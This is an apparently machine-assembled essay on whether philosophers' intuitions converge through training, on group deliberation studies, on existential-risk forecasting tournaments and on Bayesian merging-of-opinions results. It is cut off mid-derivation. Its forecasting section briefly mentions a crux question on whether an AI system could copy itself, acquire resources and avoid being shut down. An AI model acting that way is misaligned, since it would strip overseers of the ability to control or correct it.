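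If only the opinions of other philosophers can correct a philosopher's judgements, then the training that is supposed to produce expertise would look exactly like the process that produces contamination. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, rejects the argument from feedback. Andow (2018), in *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, raises a different difficulty for the defence. If training makes philosophers' intuitions more reliable, more practice should improve them further, yet philosophers don't practise them.

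Direct comparisons of philosophers and laypeople have not found the large differences that one would expect from great skill. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, uses chess as the standard. A typical international master loses to an average club player in fewer than one game in a hundred. In Edouard Machery's 2012 study of the Gödel and Schmidt case, 84% of philosophers of language and 77% of laypeople said that the name still refers to Gödel, a difference that was not statistically significant. Philosophers don't behave like masters either. Horvath observes that even Ernest Sosa, who has worked on knowledge for decades, would see a problem if his students didn't share his verdict on a case, whereas a chess amateur defers to a grandmaster.

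Horvath also considers a more modest kind of expertise, in which philosophers share ordinary people's concepts but resist irrelevant influences better. The order effects among professional philosophers count against this, and he concludes that intuitive expertise is largely a myth. However, small differences between experts and laypeople are mildly reassuring about contamination, because training can't have corrupted the verdict on the Gödel case much if it left that verdict roughly unchanged.

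Machery found more variation among different kinds of language expert. Philosophers of language and specialists in semantics tended to give Kripke's answer. Linguists who study discourse, dialects or the history of languages were more likely to say that the name refers to whoever fits the description. Their theories may have shaped their judgements, but people may also choose a field because its assumptions already seem natural.

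A similar problem affects the evidence that philosophers reason well. Prinzing and Vazquez report that philosophers are on average more logical, reflective and open-minded than other people, but that at least some of these differences seem to exist before their training in philosophy. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, which uses records from more than half a million American undergraduates, provides evidence that studying the subject also has an effect. Both findings concern general abilities and habits of mind, and a student could become better at logic without becoming a better judge of whether Wanda knows the time.

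### Disagreement as a sign of contamination

Schroer and Schroer suggest detecting contamination by looking for disagreement among specialists. If specialists all understand the question, we would expect them to agree, so when they don't, their theories are a likely cause. As evidence of disagreement, Schroer and Schroer cite a 2009 survey of 1,803 people with philosophy doctorates or academic posts. Asked whether someone survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere, 35% said yes, 31% said no and 34% gave some other answer. In the Switch trolley case, 66% would flip the switch, 7% would not, and the rest gave another answer.

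Schroer and Schroer admit that some respondents may have been reporting their theories rather than their intuitions. Disagreement has other possible causes, including temperament and the order in which people saw the cases. People can also disagree about a hard case before they have any theory of it. When researchers in Warsaw asked undergraduates about a faulty teleporter that produces two copies of a person, they split fairly evenly between "both copies are the original person" and "neither is". Philosophy courses did not noticeably change this. The puzzle differs from the one in the survey, but the result shows that a split among experts need not come from their training.

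The test's larger weakness is that it can detect the influence of theory only when people hold different theories. If an entire profession has learned the same theory, its verdicts will agree and the test will miss that influence.

### Why agreement after reflection can be weak evidence

Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and all ten say yes. A single "yes" is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. If the ten judge independently, these likelihood ratios multiply:

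1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

Someone who began at even odds should now be 98% sure that the answer is yes. But if one teacher, who is also right 60% of the time, determined all ten answers, they count as only one judgement. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the same person should be 60% sure.

An observer usually doesn't know which situation she is looking at, and even a slight suspicion of a shared source matters a great deal. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a teacher fixed every answer and a 90% chance that the ten are independent. The probability of ten yeses is

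- if the true answer is yes: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.065
- if the true answer is no: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.040.

The ratio is about 1.6, hardly better than a single opinion. The table gives the results for other degrees of suspicion.

| Initial chance of a shared teacher | Likelihood ratio of ten yeses | Probability of yes, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 98% |
| 1% | 2.9 | 74% |
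| 10% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 60% |

The ratio falls so fast because ten independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree. Even when yes is the right answer, all ten say yes only 0.6% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a strong sign of a common source. The observer who began with a 10% suspicion that there was a teacher should end up about 95% sure.

The suspicion that judges share a teacher matters much less on easy questions, though philosophers rarely argue over those. If each judge is right 95% of the time, ten independent judges will often be unanimous. Even with a 10% chance that the judges share a teacher, their unanimity favours their answer by a likelihood ratio of about 127.

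Agreement can also lose value as evidence while the individual judges improve. Suppose the teacher is right 80% of the time and all ten students adopt her answer. Each student is now more reliable than before, and more reliable than a majority vote of ten independent judges, which would be right about 73% of the time if a coin toss settled ties. But the students' unanimous yes has a likelihood ratio of only 4, the same as the teacher's answer alone, and it would still be 4 with a thousand students.

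If philosophers agree more about a case after years of reflection, the value of that agreement depends on how it came about. They may each have noticed the same feature of the case, or they may have learned the same verdict from a textbook. Laypeople's verdicts aren't fully independent either, because people who share a language and an upbringing can share a mistake. But training adds another shared influence, which is probably strongest for the famous cases that philosophers cite most often.

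### Learning from a teacher and learning from the case

Students can change their minds after a class without their judgement being contaminated. One student may change her verdict because she now sees that Wanda's belief was true only by luck. She should then be able to spot the same kind of luck in a story she has never read. Another may remember that the correct answer about the clock is "she doesn't know". He may hold no theory of knowledge, so this isn't quite theory contamination, but his answer depends on his teacher's just as a contaminated one would.

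*Forming Impressions*, a Brains Blog post on expertise, challenges the idea that theory and argument should leave intuitions unchanged. On this view, reasoning can properly change a person's intuitions, and much of philosophy consists of people talking each other into better ones. Likewise, people who seek reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and case judgements until they fit together, deliberately let theories change their verdicts. This is a reasonable way to form opinions, but anyone who adopts it must give up the comparison between intuitions and scientific data, and can't cite the agreement of people a theory has persuaded as independent evidence for that theory.

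Researchers can test for the difference by recording verdicts before and after training. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel did this at the University of Warsaw with 226 undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science. The students judged ten well-known cases at the start of each of their six semesters and again after finishing their degrees. The researchers combined each answer with the student's confidence into a score from −5 to +5.

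The philosophy and cognitive science students began with similar views on a case like Wanda's. Epistemology classes discussed such cases in the first semester, and by the next test the philosophy students had moved about 2.3 points further than the others towards denying knowledge. In another case, a man sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The philosophy students at first tended to say that he knows it is a barn, but after the first semester they tended to say that he doesn't, which is the textbook answer. The cognitive science students continued to say that he knows.

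Specialists may not accept the textbook answer to the barn case. Horvath reports that in a study he and Wiegmann published in 2016, expert epistemologists were quite divided, but on average they judged, as laypeople did, that people in such cases have knowledge. A later study by other researchers, however, found the average philosopher and the average layperson on opposite sides of a similar case. If the 2016 result is right, the students were converging on an answer that is more common in textbooks than among specialists.

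If the students had acquired a general skill, their verdicts should also have changed on cases they hadn't been taught. The researchers found no persuasive evidence of this. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, ethics courses coincided with changes on two moral cases but not on the experience machine, a device that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. The researchers suggest, without accusing anyone of indoctrination, that most of the changes came from students adopting their teachers' beliefs. Courses often require students to learn the standard analysis of a case, and students may then simply accept it.

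This is the best available evidence that training spreads particular verdicts, but the test of whether its effects carry over to untaught cases was fairly weak, because the classes left out only two of the ten cases. One was the experience machine, where students confidently gave the usual answer from the start and so had little room to improve. The other was Truetemp, in which surgeons alter a man without his knowledge so that he always forms correct beliefs about the temperature. The groups did diverge on this case after the first semester, but mainly because the cognitive science students changed their answers. Commenters at Daily Nous also objected that undergraduates are not professional philosophers. One of the researchers replied that some defenders of expertise say it begins to develop at that stage. A stronger test would use new cases written for each skill the course is meant to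 teach, and would follow some students through a doctorate.

Researchers could also assign students at random to study rival theories. Half of a class could study reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, and the other half the view that knowledge also requires reasons the person is aware of. Both groups would judge the Truetemp case before and after the course. If the course helps them understand the case, their judgements should move in the same direction. If theory contaminates their judgements, those who studied reliabilism should become more willing to say that the man knows the temperature, and the others less willing.

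Even such a split could arise without contamination, because each theory draws attention to a real feature of the case that the other half of the class may have missed. To test for this, the experimenters could next teach each group the other theory and ask again. Everyone would then have studied the same material, so any remaining gap would be an order effect favouring the theory taught first or last. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In the classes on the ethics of eating meat, the comparison group studied charity rather than an opposing view of eating meat.

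An easier method is to look for verdicts that a theory's defenders give even though they dislike them. Suppose neutral judges say that Truetemp lacks knowledge 60% of the time if he really lacks it and 40% of the time if he has it. A biased reliabilist judges the same way, except that half the time she would have said he lacks knowledge, she talks herself into saying he knows. She then says he lacks knowledge 30% of the time if he does and 20% if he doesn't. The likelihood ratio is still 1.5, so this unwelcome verdict is as informative as a neutral judge's. She says that he knows, which suits her theory, 80% of the time if he does and 70% if he doesn't. That ratio is only 1.14, so the welcome verdict is very weak evidence.

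Actual reliabilists show how hard this is to apply. Philosophers commonly treat Truetemp as a case against reliabilism, which would suggest that even reliabilists are inclined to say the man lacks knowledge. But Schroer and Schroer suspect that some reliabilists mean only that he lacks a specially human kind of knowledge, and would grant him the kind that animals have. They admit that this is speculation. If they are right, these reliabilists use the same words as other philosophers but, because of their theory, mean something different. A reliabilist might also concede that the man lacks knowledge because she learned as a student that this was the standard answer. Her concession would then be independent of her theory, but it would still depend on what she was taught.

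## Group deliberation and long exchanges between forecasters

A person thinking alone can use only the reasons she remembers or comes up with, and nobody tells her when one of them is bad. In a discussion she hears other people's reasons and has to defend her own. Whether this brings people's judgements closer together seems to depend a lot on who takes part and how the discussion is run.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

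In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report an experiment with 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group contained people from only one city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after their group tried to agree on an answer.

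The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of the same group agreed more closely afterwards, while the gap between the two cities grew. People gave their final opinions privately, so they weren't just going along with the group in public.

Suppose three people in Boulder rate their support for a proposal at 60, 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and three in Colorado Springs rate theirs at 20, 30 and 40. After each group discusses the proposal separately, the Boulder ratings are 75, 80 and 85, and the Colorado Springs ratings are 15, 20 and 25. The widest gap within each group has halved from 20 points to 10, so an observer of only one group would report convergence, but the gap between the group averages has grown from 40 points to 60.

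Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes a regular pattern in which discussion tends to move a group and its members further in the direction they already leaned. He offers two main explanations. The first is social. Someone who thinks of herself as a firm supporter may discover that she is only an average one in the group, and take a stronger position to keep her place. The second is that members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side, so they hear many new reasons to go further and few to reconsider.

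The second explanation is compatible with everyone reasoning sensibly. Suppose six people each hold odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a claim, because each knows one argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 that the others haven't heard. If the arguments are independent, someone who has heard all six should reach odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1. But if all six got their argument from the same newspaper article, the discussion adds nothing and they should stay at 2 to 1. They should also consider how the group came together. If people in Boulder can guess that a group in Colorado Springs would have produced six equally good arguments on the other side, they should end up close to even odds.

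Comparing people before and after a discussion can't fully separate the effect of talking from the effect of thinking about the topic. Tesser found that thinking alone can make attitudes more extreme. But it would not obviously make the members of a group more alike, so the discussion probably caused some of the convergence.

### A weekend with the other side

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which brings together people who disagree. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, survey them, and send everyone a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then talk in small mixed groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree with one another, and fill in the survey again in private, without being asked to reach a consensus.

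America in One Room, held in September 2019, brought together 523 registered voters from 47 states for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 49 proposals beforehand, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of them. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26 by the end of the weekend, and the movement was statistically significant on 19.

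Both parties changed their views, but on different subjects. Republicans shifted most on immigration. Before the weekend, about four in five of them wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States, and afterwards only about two in five did. Democrats became less keen on some expensive economic proposals, such as a government savings bond for every newborn child. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues also report that the parties disliked each other much less afterwards.

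A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Comparing the two groups accounts for changes of opinion caused by the news, and for the fact that unusually large gaps, like those on the 26 proposals, tend to shrink when people answer a second time. The control group can't show how people who would never spend a weekend on politics would respond if they attended.

The changes in opinion don't seem to have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website of the Hoover Institution, describes the moderation of attitudes as a short-run effect and asks students why people went back to their old views. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up about a year later and found that participants voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attribute to greater civic engagement. A weekend of deliberation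 may therefore have a lasting effect on political participation even if opinions of particular policies drift back.

A reversal doesn't show that the moderate opinions were mistaken. People went home to friends and news sources that mostly supported their original views, and they probably forgot some of what they had heard from the other side. But a politician who cited the Sunday survey as the public's considered judgement would be citing opinions that many of the participants later gave up.

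### What made the difference

The two studies differ in more than whether their groups were like-minded or mixed, so group composition may not be the only reason that the Colorado groups polarised and those in America in One Room converged. The Colorado groups had no balanced briefing to supply arguments that nobody in the room knew, and no moderator to draw out a quiet dissenter or stop one person from dominating. They also had to seek a common answer, which puts pressure on anyone who disagrees, while the participants in America in One Room did not.

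To separate these influences, researchers have to change one at a time. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund came close to this in a Finnish experiment published in 2019. All their groups were like-minded, but some talked freely while others had a facilitator and rules for discussion. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme. This suggests that composition alone doesn't decide the outcome, but the experiment can't show whether the facilitator or the rules mattered, because each group had both or neither.

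Briefings and moderators could also produce agreement for a bad reason. Whoever writes the briefing chooses the arguments everyone reads, so a fault in it would affect both parties alike. Their agreement would then count for much less than the number of people suggests, as it does when students learn a verdict from the same teacher. Fishkin's organisers reduce this risk by having advisers from different sides check the materials. Even so, if Democrats and Republicans both move towards the middle, that is evidence that they can compromise or understand each other, but only weak evidence that the middle is right.

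If people converge because they have found the better answer, separate groups discussing the same question should converge on the same one. Researchers have partly tested this with panels that assess hospital care and applications for research funding. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*. Discussion increased agreement within each panel, but it did not increase agreement between panels that had discussed the same case, and often reduced it.

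This is a worse sign than the Colorado result, because the panels did not come from opposing political camps. The members of each panel had come to agree more for some reason specific to their own discussion. One of the funding studies suggested that the reason was talk about how to use the scoring scale. If one panel decides that a 2 means outstanding work and another decides that it means merely good work, the two panels will score the same work differently even though the members of each panel agree.

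### Whether the first speaker sways a discussion

An order effect could also explain why panels' answers diverge. If everyone follows whoever speaks first, panels whose first speakers happen to hold different views will settle on different answers. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where reviewers score papers independently and then discuss them online.

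The experiment covered 1,544 papers whose reviewers disagreed and whose outcome seemed uncertain. For a random half, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. They invited both reviewers so that the mix of participants would stay the same and only the order would differ. None of the 2,797 reviewers knew about the experiment.

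| | Favourable reviewer asked to open | Unfavourable reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Discussions the most favourable reviewer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions the least favourable reviewer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Opening reviewer's average initial score (1 to 6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in average score, all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

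Slightly fewer papers were accepted when a favourable reviewer was asked to open the discussion, whereas more should have been if the first speaker had swayed the others. The difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error running from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. The requests changed who opened in only about 44% of discussions, which dilutes any effect. Dividing the upper limit by 0.44 adjusts for this. Where the opener did change, a favourable opening is unlikely to have raised the acceptance rate by more than two or three points.

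The reviewers moved towards one another, apparently by compromising. The spread of scores for each paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average did not change. Reviewers who opened with a high score lowered it a little, those who opened with a low score raised it, and changes by the others offset the remaining difference.

This is strong evidence against primacy in this setting, but primacy was unlikely to appear there. Every reviewer had already written a review, so they all had a view of the paper before they read the opening message. They could also see one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and discussions averaged only a little over four messages. People who join a discussion with no opinion might follow the first speaker much more readily. In a 2020 preprint of the study, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues add that some of the papers may not have been borderline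 after all. The conference's area chairs, who oversee the discussions, later classed 30% of the papers in the experiment as borderline, compared with 18% of the rest.

Earlier laboratory studies reported that the first solution proposed predicts a group's decision better than the members' initial opinions do. But in most of those studies, the person who proposed it had volunteered to speak. Volunteers may be more forceful than the others and would perhaps have prevailed whenever they spoke. They may also have listened long enough to sense what the group would accept. The peer-review trial avoids both problems by assigning the speaking order at random. Having everyone write down a view before the meeting would probably help a committee worried about the first speaker's influence, although the trial didn't compare discussions with and without this step.

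### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts have an advantage over policies and conference papers because they can eventually be checked against events. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the risk of global disaster from AI, engineered diseases, nuclear war and other causes. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years away.

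The exchange had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then worked in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team also read another team's reasoning. Participants therefore talked within their own group first, as in the Colorado study, and with the other group later, as in America in One Room. Any solidarity formed in the early teams could have affected how their members heard the later arguments.

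The organisers couldn't pay people for accuracy about the year 2100, so they offered bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded others and for predicting other participants' forecasts, which the institute calls intersubjective accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, says the hope was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good forecasts.

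The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The table shows the final median forecasts. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
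| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

These figures describe a disagreement in 2022 and are not current estimates. Neither side moved the other much, so the gap must have been about as wide at the start. The two groups were much further apart in percentage points on extinction from AI than on extinction from nuclear war, but the ratios were similar, with the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The experts may have had a particular view about AI, or they may just have been more willing to assign higher probabilities to disasters. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the second explanation is at least part of the answer.

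People also struggle to state such small probabilities consistently. In a separate survey of the public, respondents gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, and an employee of the institute expected the wording to affect them less. Still, the difference between 0.38% and 3% may be slightly less meaningful than it looks.

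### Why four months of argument changed so little

The tournament's organisers suspect that participants were looking for support for what they already thought. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that this would help explain the result, which would be puzzling if everyone were patiently weighing evidence like a Bayesian. They suggest that people search for confirmation more freely when no event will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and also overestimated how worried the others were.

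Another explanation fits the first of these findings equally well. A person may believe that AI will develop much as other people expect for some years and then become dangerous. Her forecasts would then be ordinary in the short run and extreme in the long run, even if the lack of feedback had no effect on them. One could test the organisers' explanation by telling some participants that a panel would grade their long-range reasoning next month and seeing whether their forecasts became more moderate.

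Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One had never seen a slow exchange of written comments change anyone's mind on such a complicated question, and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. Teammates' feedback often took more than a week, and by then this participant had forgotten most of the details. Others' notes seemed hasty and took effort to read. Each team had about a dozen members, mostly under anonymous usernames, and the same participant thought groups of three to five would have been more engaging. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

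If they are right, we can learn less from the tournament about the limits of argument than its length suggests, because four months can include very little real exchange. America in One Room lasted only a few days, but participants met face to face in moderated discussions, and their views changed, at least for a while. The incentives may also have mattered, since a bonus for persuading others encourages people to argue well but doesn't reward them for changing their own minds.

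Dropouts complicate any comparison of opinions before and after deliberation. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, so that their median is 6%. If the two least worried leave, the median rises to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. Dropouts could also hide a real change. The experts who signed up were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where people discuss such risks a great deal, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

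The institute also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what will happen, and it is probably easier for people whose own opinions are close to the majority's, so this finding may not be a good reason to trust the lower estimates.

### Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics

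In 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive exchange on AI alone, which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the following year. It included eleven AI experts who were worried about the technology and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over about two months they read background material, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The organisers asked them to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk.

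In 2023, the 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median among the worried group fell from 25% to 20%, and among the sceptics it rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group moved towards the other, but the gap between the medians narrowed only from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and the organisers concluded that neither group had substantially updated.

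Some explanations for the continued disagreement in the tournament are less likely to apply here, because the participants talked directly and the organisers judged that each side had engaged seriously and understood the other's arguments. The organisers also found little sign that the two sides had different expectations for the next few years. The disagreement was mostly about what would happen later and about how to reason. The sceptics tended to think that drastic change comes slowly and that a claim about the end of humanity needs very strong evidence. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what a system more capable than people might do.

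The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. So much of the dispute was about how soon things might go wrong, and how completely, and the sceptics were more concerned about AI than one would infer from the 0.12% figure.

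The most useful crux was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one point of the 20-point gap. There is a mathematical reason why more useful questions are scarce when people agree about the near future.

Suppose both sides give a crux event a 30% chance. A worried participant would go from 20% to 34% if it happened and to 14% if it didn't, which averages out at her current 20% (0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 14). If, for simplicity, the sceptic stays near zero either way, the gap between them will be 34 or 14 points, and its expected size is still 20. Now suppose the worried participant gives the event a 50% chance and would move to 26% if it happened and 14% if it didn't, while the sceptic gives it 10%. Someone who splits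 the difference and gives it 30% expects a gap of 0.3 × 26 + 0.7 × 14 = 17.6 points. A short-range question can therefore be expected to narrow a long-range dispute only if the two sides make different predictions about it, and these two groups mostly didn't.

### Scoring the short-range questions

The 2022 tournament also included dozens of questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 that had been resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts did equally well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a small, statistically insignificant difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Superforecasters and experts both beat members of the public but didn't beat simple algorithms.

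The direction of their errors varied. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts had been 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

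Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less accurate about hydrogen but more accurate about mathematics.

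The groups' scores tied overall, so they give no general reason to trust one group over the other about 2100. The errors on AI count somewhat against forecasters who were calm because they expected slow progress. They count much less against those who expected rapid progress and thought it would be safe, and the sceptics in the later exchange mostly agreed that very powerful AI was likely this century. They disagreed with the worried group about what such systems would do, and AI winning a medal in mathematics is little evidence about that.

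## Mathematical results and simulations of convergence

The forecasters who argued about AI had only a few months and little evidence that could settle their dispute. With a mathematical model, researchers can work out whether two people must end up agreeing if the evidence never runs out. In the best-known result, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who start with different opinions and watch the same events for ever will eventually make the same predictions, provided that they "agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.

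### When shared evidence must bring people together

Suppose Ada and Ben watch someone toss a bent coin. Ada starts out thinking every bias is equally likely. Ben suspects that the coin favours heads, and starts with the opinion Ada would hold after seeing seven heads and one tail. The table shows the probability each of them gives to heads on the next toss if 30% of the tosses so far have landed heads.

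| Tosses seen | Ada | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 10 | 33% | 55% | 22 points |
| 100 | 30.4% | 34.5% | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 30.5% | 0.5 points |

The eight imaginary tosses Ben starts with matter less and less as real tosses accumulate. The theorem also covers future events beyond the next toss. Even for the event on which Ada and Ben disagree most, however complicated it is, the gap between their probabilities shrinks towards zero.

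The condition about possible events is strict because it applies to infinite sequences as well as finite ones. If Ada is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time and Ben is certain that the figure is 61%, both think that any finite run of tosses could happen. But Ada gives zero probability to a long-run share of 61%, so they will always disagree by one percentage point.

The condition can also hold in only one direction. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the general rule that if Ada allows every possibility Ben does, Ben is certain that they will come to agree. Suppose Ben is sure the coin is fair, while Ada gives this a 10% chance and spreads the rest over all the other biases. Ben is certain that Ada will come round to his view, but Ada thinks there is a 90% chance she never will.

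*Convergence of opinions* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that replaces probability with betting. If two forecasters' predictions fail to converge, a gambler can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against that forecaster. This gives people who disagree a practical way to find out who is wrong, but only if the bets pay out. A bet about human extinction by 2100 would not pay out in time to be useful. The 1962 theorem also sets no deadline for agreement.

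People can converge without being Bayesians. Suppose Ada and Ben start at 90% and 10% and both follow the belief-adjustment formula, with each supporting item closing a fifth of the gap to certainty and each opposing item removing a fifth of the belief. Every item they share then shrinks the difference between them by a fifth, so ten items reduce it from 80 points to about 9. But their beliefs never settle, because new items move them as strongly as earlier ones did, and both keep shifting toward whatever they read last.

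### Agreeing about the evidence but not about what it means

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predictions of what people will observe, but people usually care about what those observations are evidence for. Economists studying a policy, for example, want to know its effects rather than what the next paper will estimate. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that two people can come to agree completely about future observations and still disagree about what those observations mean.

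In the standard model of learning, people know how reliable the evidence is. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption slightly. Suppose the town's charge either shortens journeys or lengthens them, and drivers send in reports that say "shorter" or "longer". Ada is 99% sure that the reports' accuracy is between 69.5% and 70.5%. She leaves a 1% chance that she is wrong about the drivers and that any accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Ben thinks the same, except that he expects an accuracy of 72%. Ada starts with a probability of one third that the charge shortens journeys, and Ben starts with two thirds. The table shows what Bayes' rule requires them to believe if exactly 70% of the reports say "shorter".

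| Reports read | Ada's belief that journeys are shorter | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

A hundred reports are too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 72%, so both of them take the reports as strong evidence. After 20,000, Ben can see that the share saying "shorter" isn't the 72% he expected. He then relies on his 1% doubt, under which a good scheme with drivers who are right 70% of the time is no more likely than a bad scheme with drivers who are right 30% of the time. The reports therefore give him no evidence about whether the scheme is good, and he returns to his starting belief. By then both predict that 70% of future reports will say "shorter", as the 1962 theorem requires.

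Ada could have foreseen this. Before reading anything, she was about 99% sure that she would learn the truth and that Ben would not, and Ben expected the reverse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any model in which people know how reliable the signals are, some arbitrarily small amount of added uncertainty makes both people nearly certain that they will have a lasting and substantial disagreement. They also prove that the two people's beliefs will be very close for a long time before that disagreement emerges. A researcher who stopped after 1,000 reports would wrongly conclude that Ada and Ben had converged for good.

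Ben's doubt is odd, though, because once he gives up on 72%, he ought to think 70% far more likely than 30%. If we correct for this, whether disagreement remains depends on how quickly his probabilities fall as the accuracy gets further from the 72% he expected. If they follow a bell curve, he favours 70% over 30% more and more strongly as his uncertainty shrinks, and agreement returns. If they fall more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, his preference for 70% never becomes overwhelming, and some disagreement remains.

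The assumption that people keep some doubt about their evidence is realistic. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would suspect their instruments. The capital punishment experiments also show that people with different opinions judge the same study differently. But no real dispute involves thousands of comparable observations of constant reliability. The result is more useful as a reason not to assume that people with the same evidence must eventually agree than as an explanation of any particular dispute.

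### When people misread evidence against their favourite

Ada and Ben read the same word on each report, but the people modelled in Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) sometimes mistake evidence against their view for evidence in favour of it. In the model, a person at first thinks two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely. She receives a series of independent signals, each of which favours the true hypothesis with probability *t*, which is above one half. While she favours neither hypothesis, she reads signals correctly. Once she favours one, she still reads supporting signals correctly, but she misreads each opposing signal as a supporting one with probability *q*. Unaware of this, she applies Bayes' rule to the signals she thinks she saw.

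Suppose she favours the wrong hypothesis. The next signal really supports it with probability 1 − *t*. With probability *t* the signal opposes it, and she then misreads the signal with probability *q*. So

probability that she sees support for the wrong hypothesis = (1 − *t*) + *qt*.

Her mistake tends to reinforce itself if this is more than one half:

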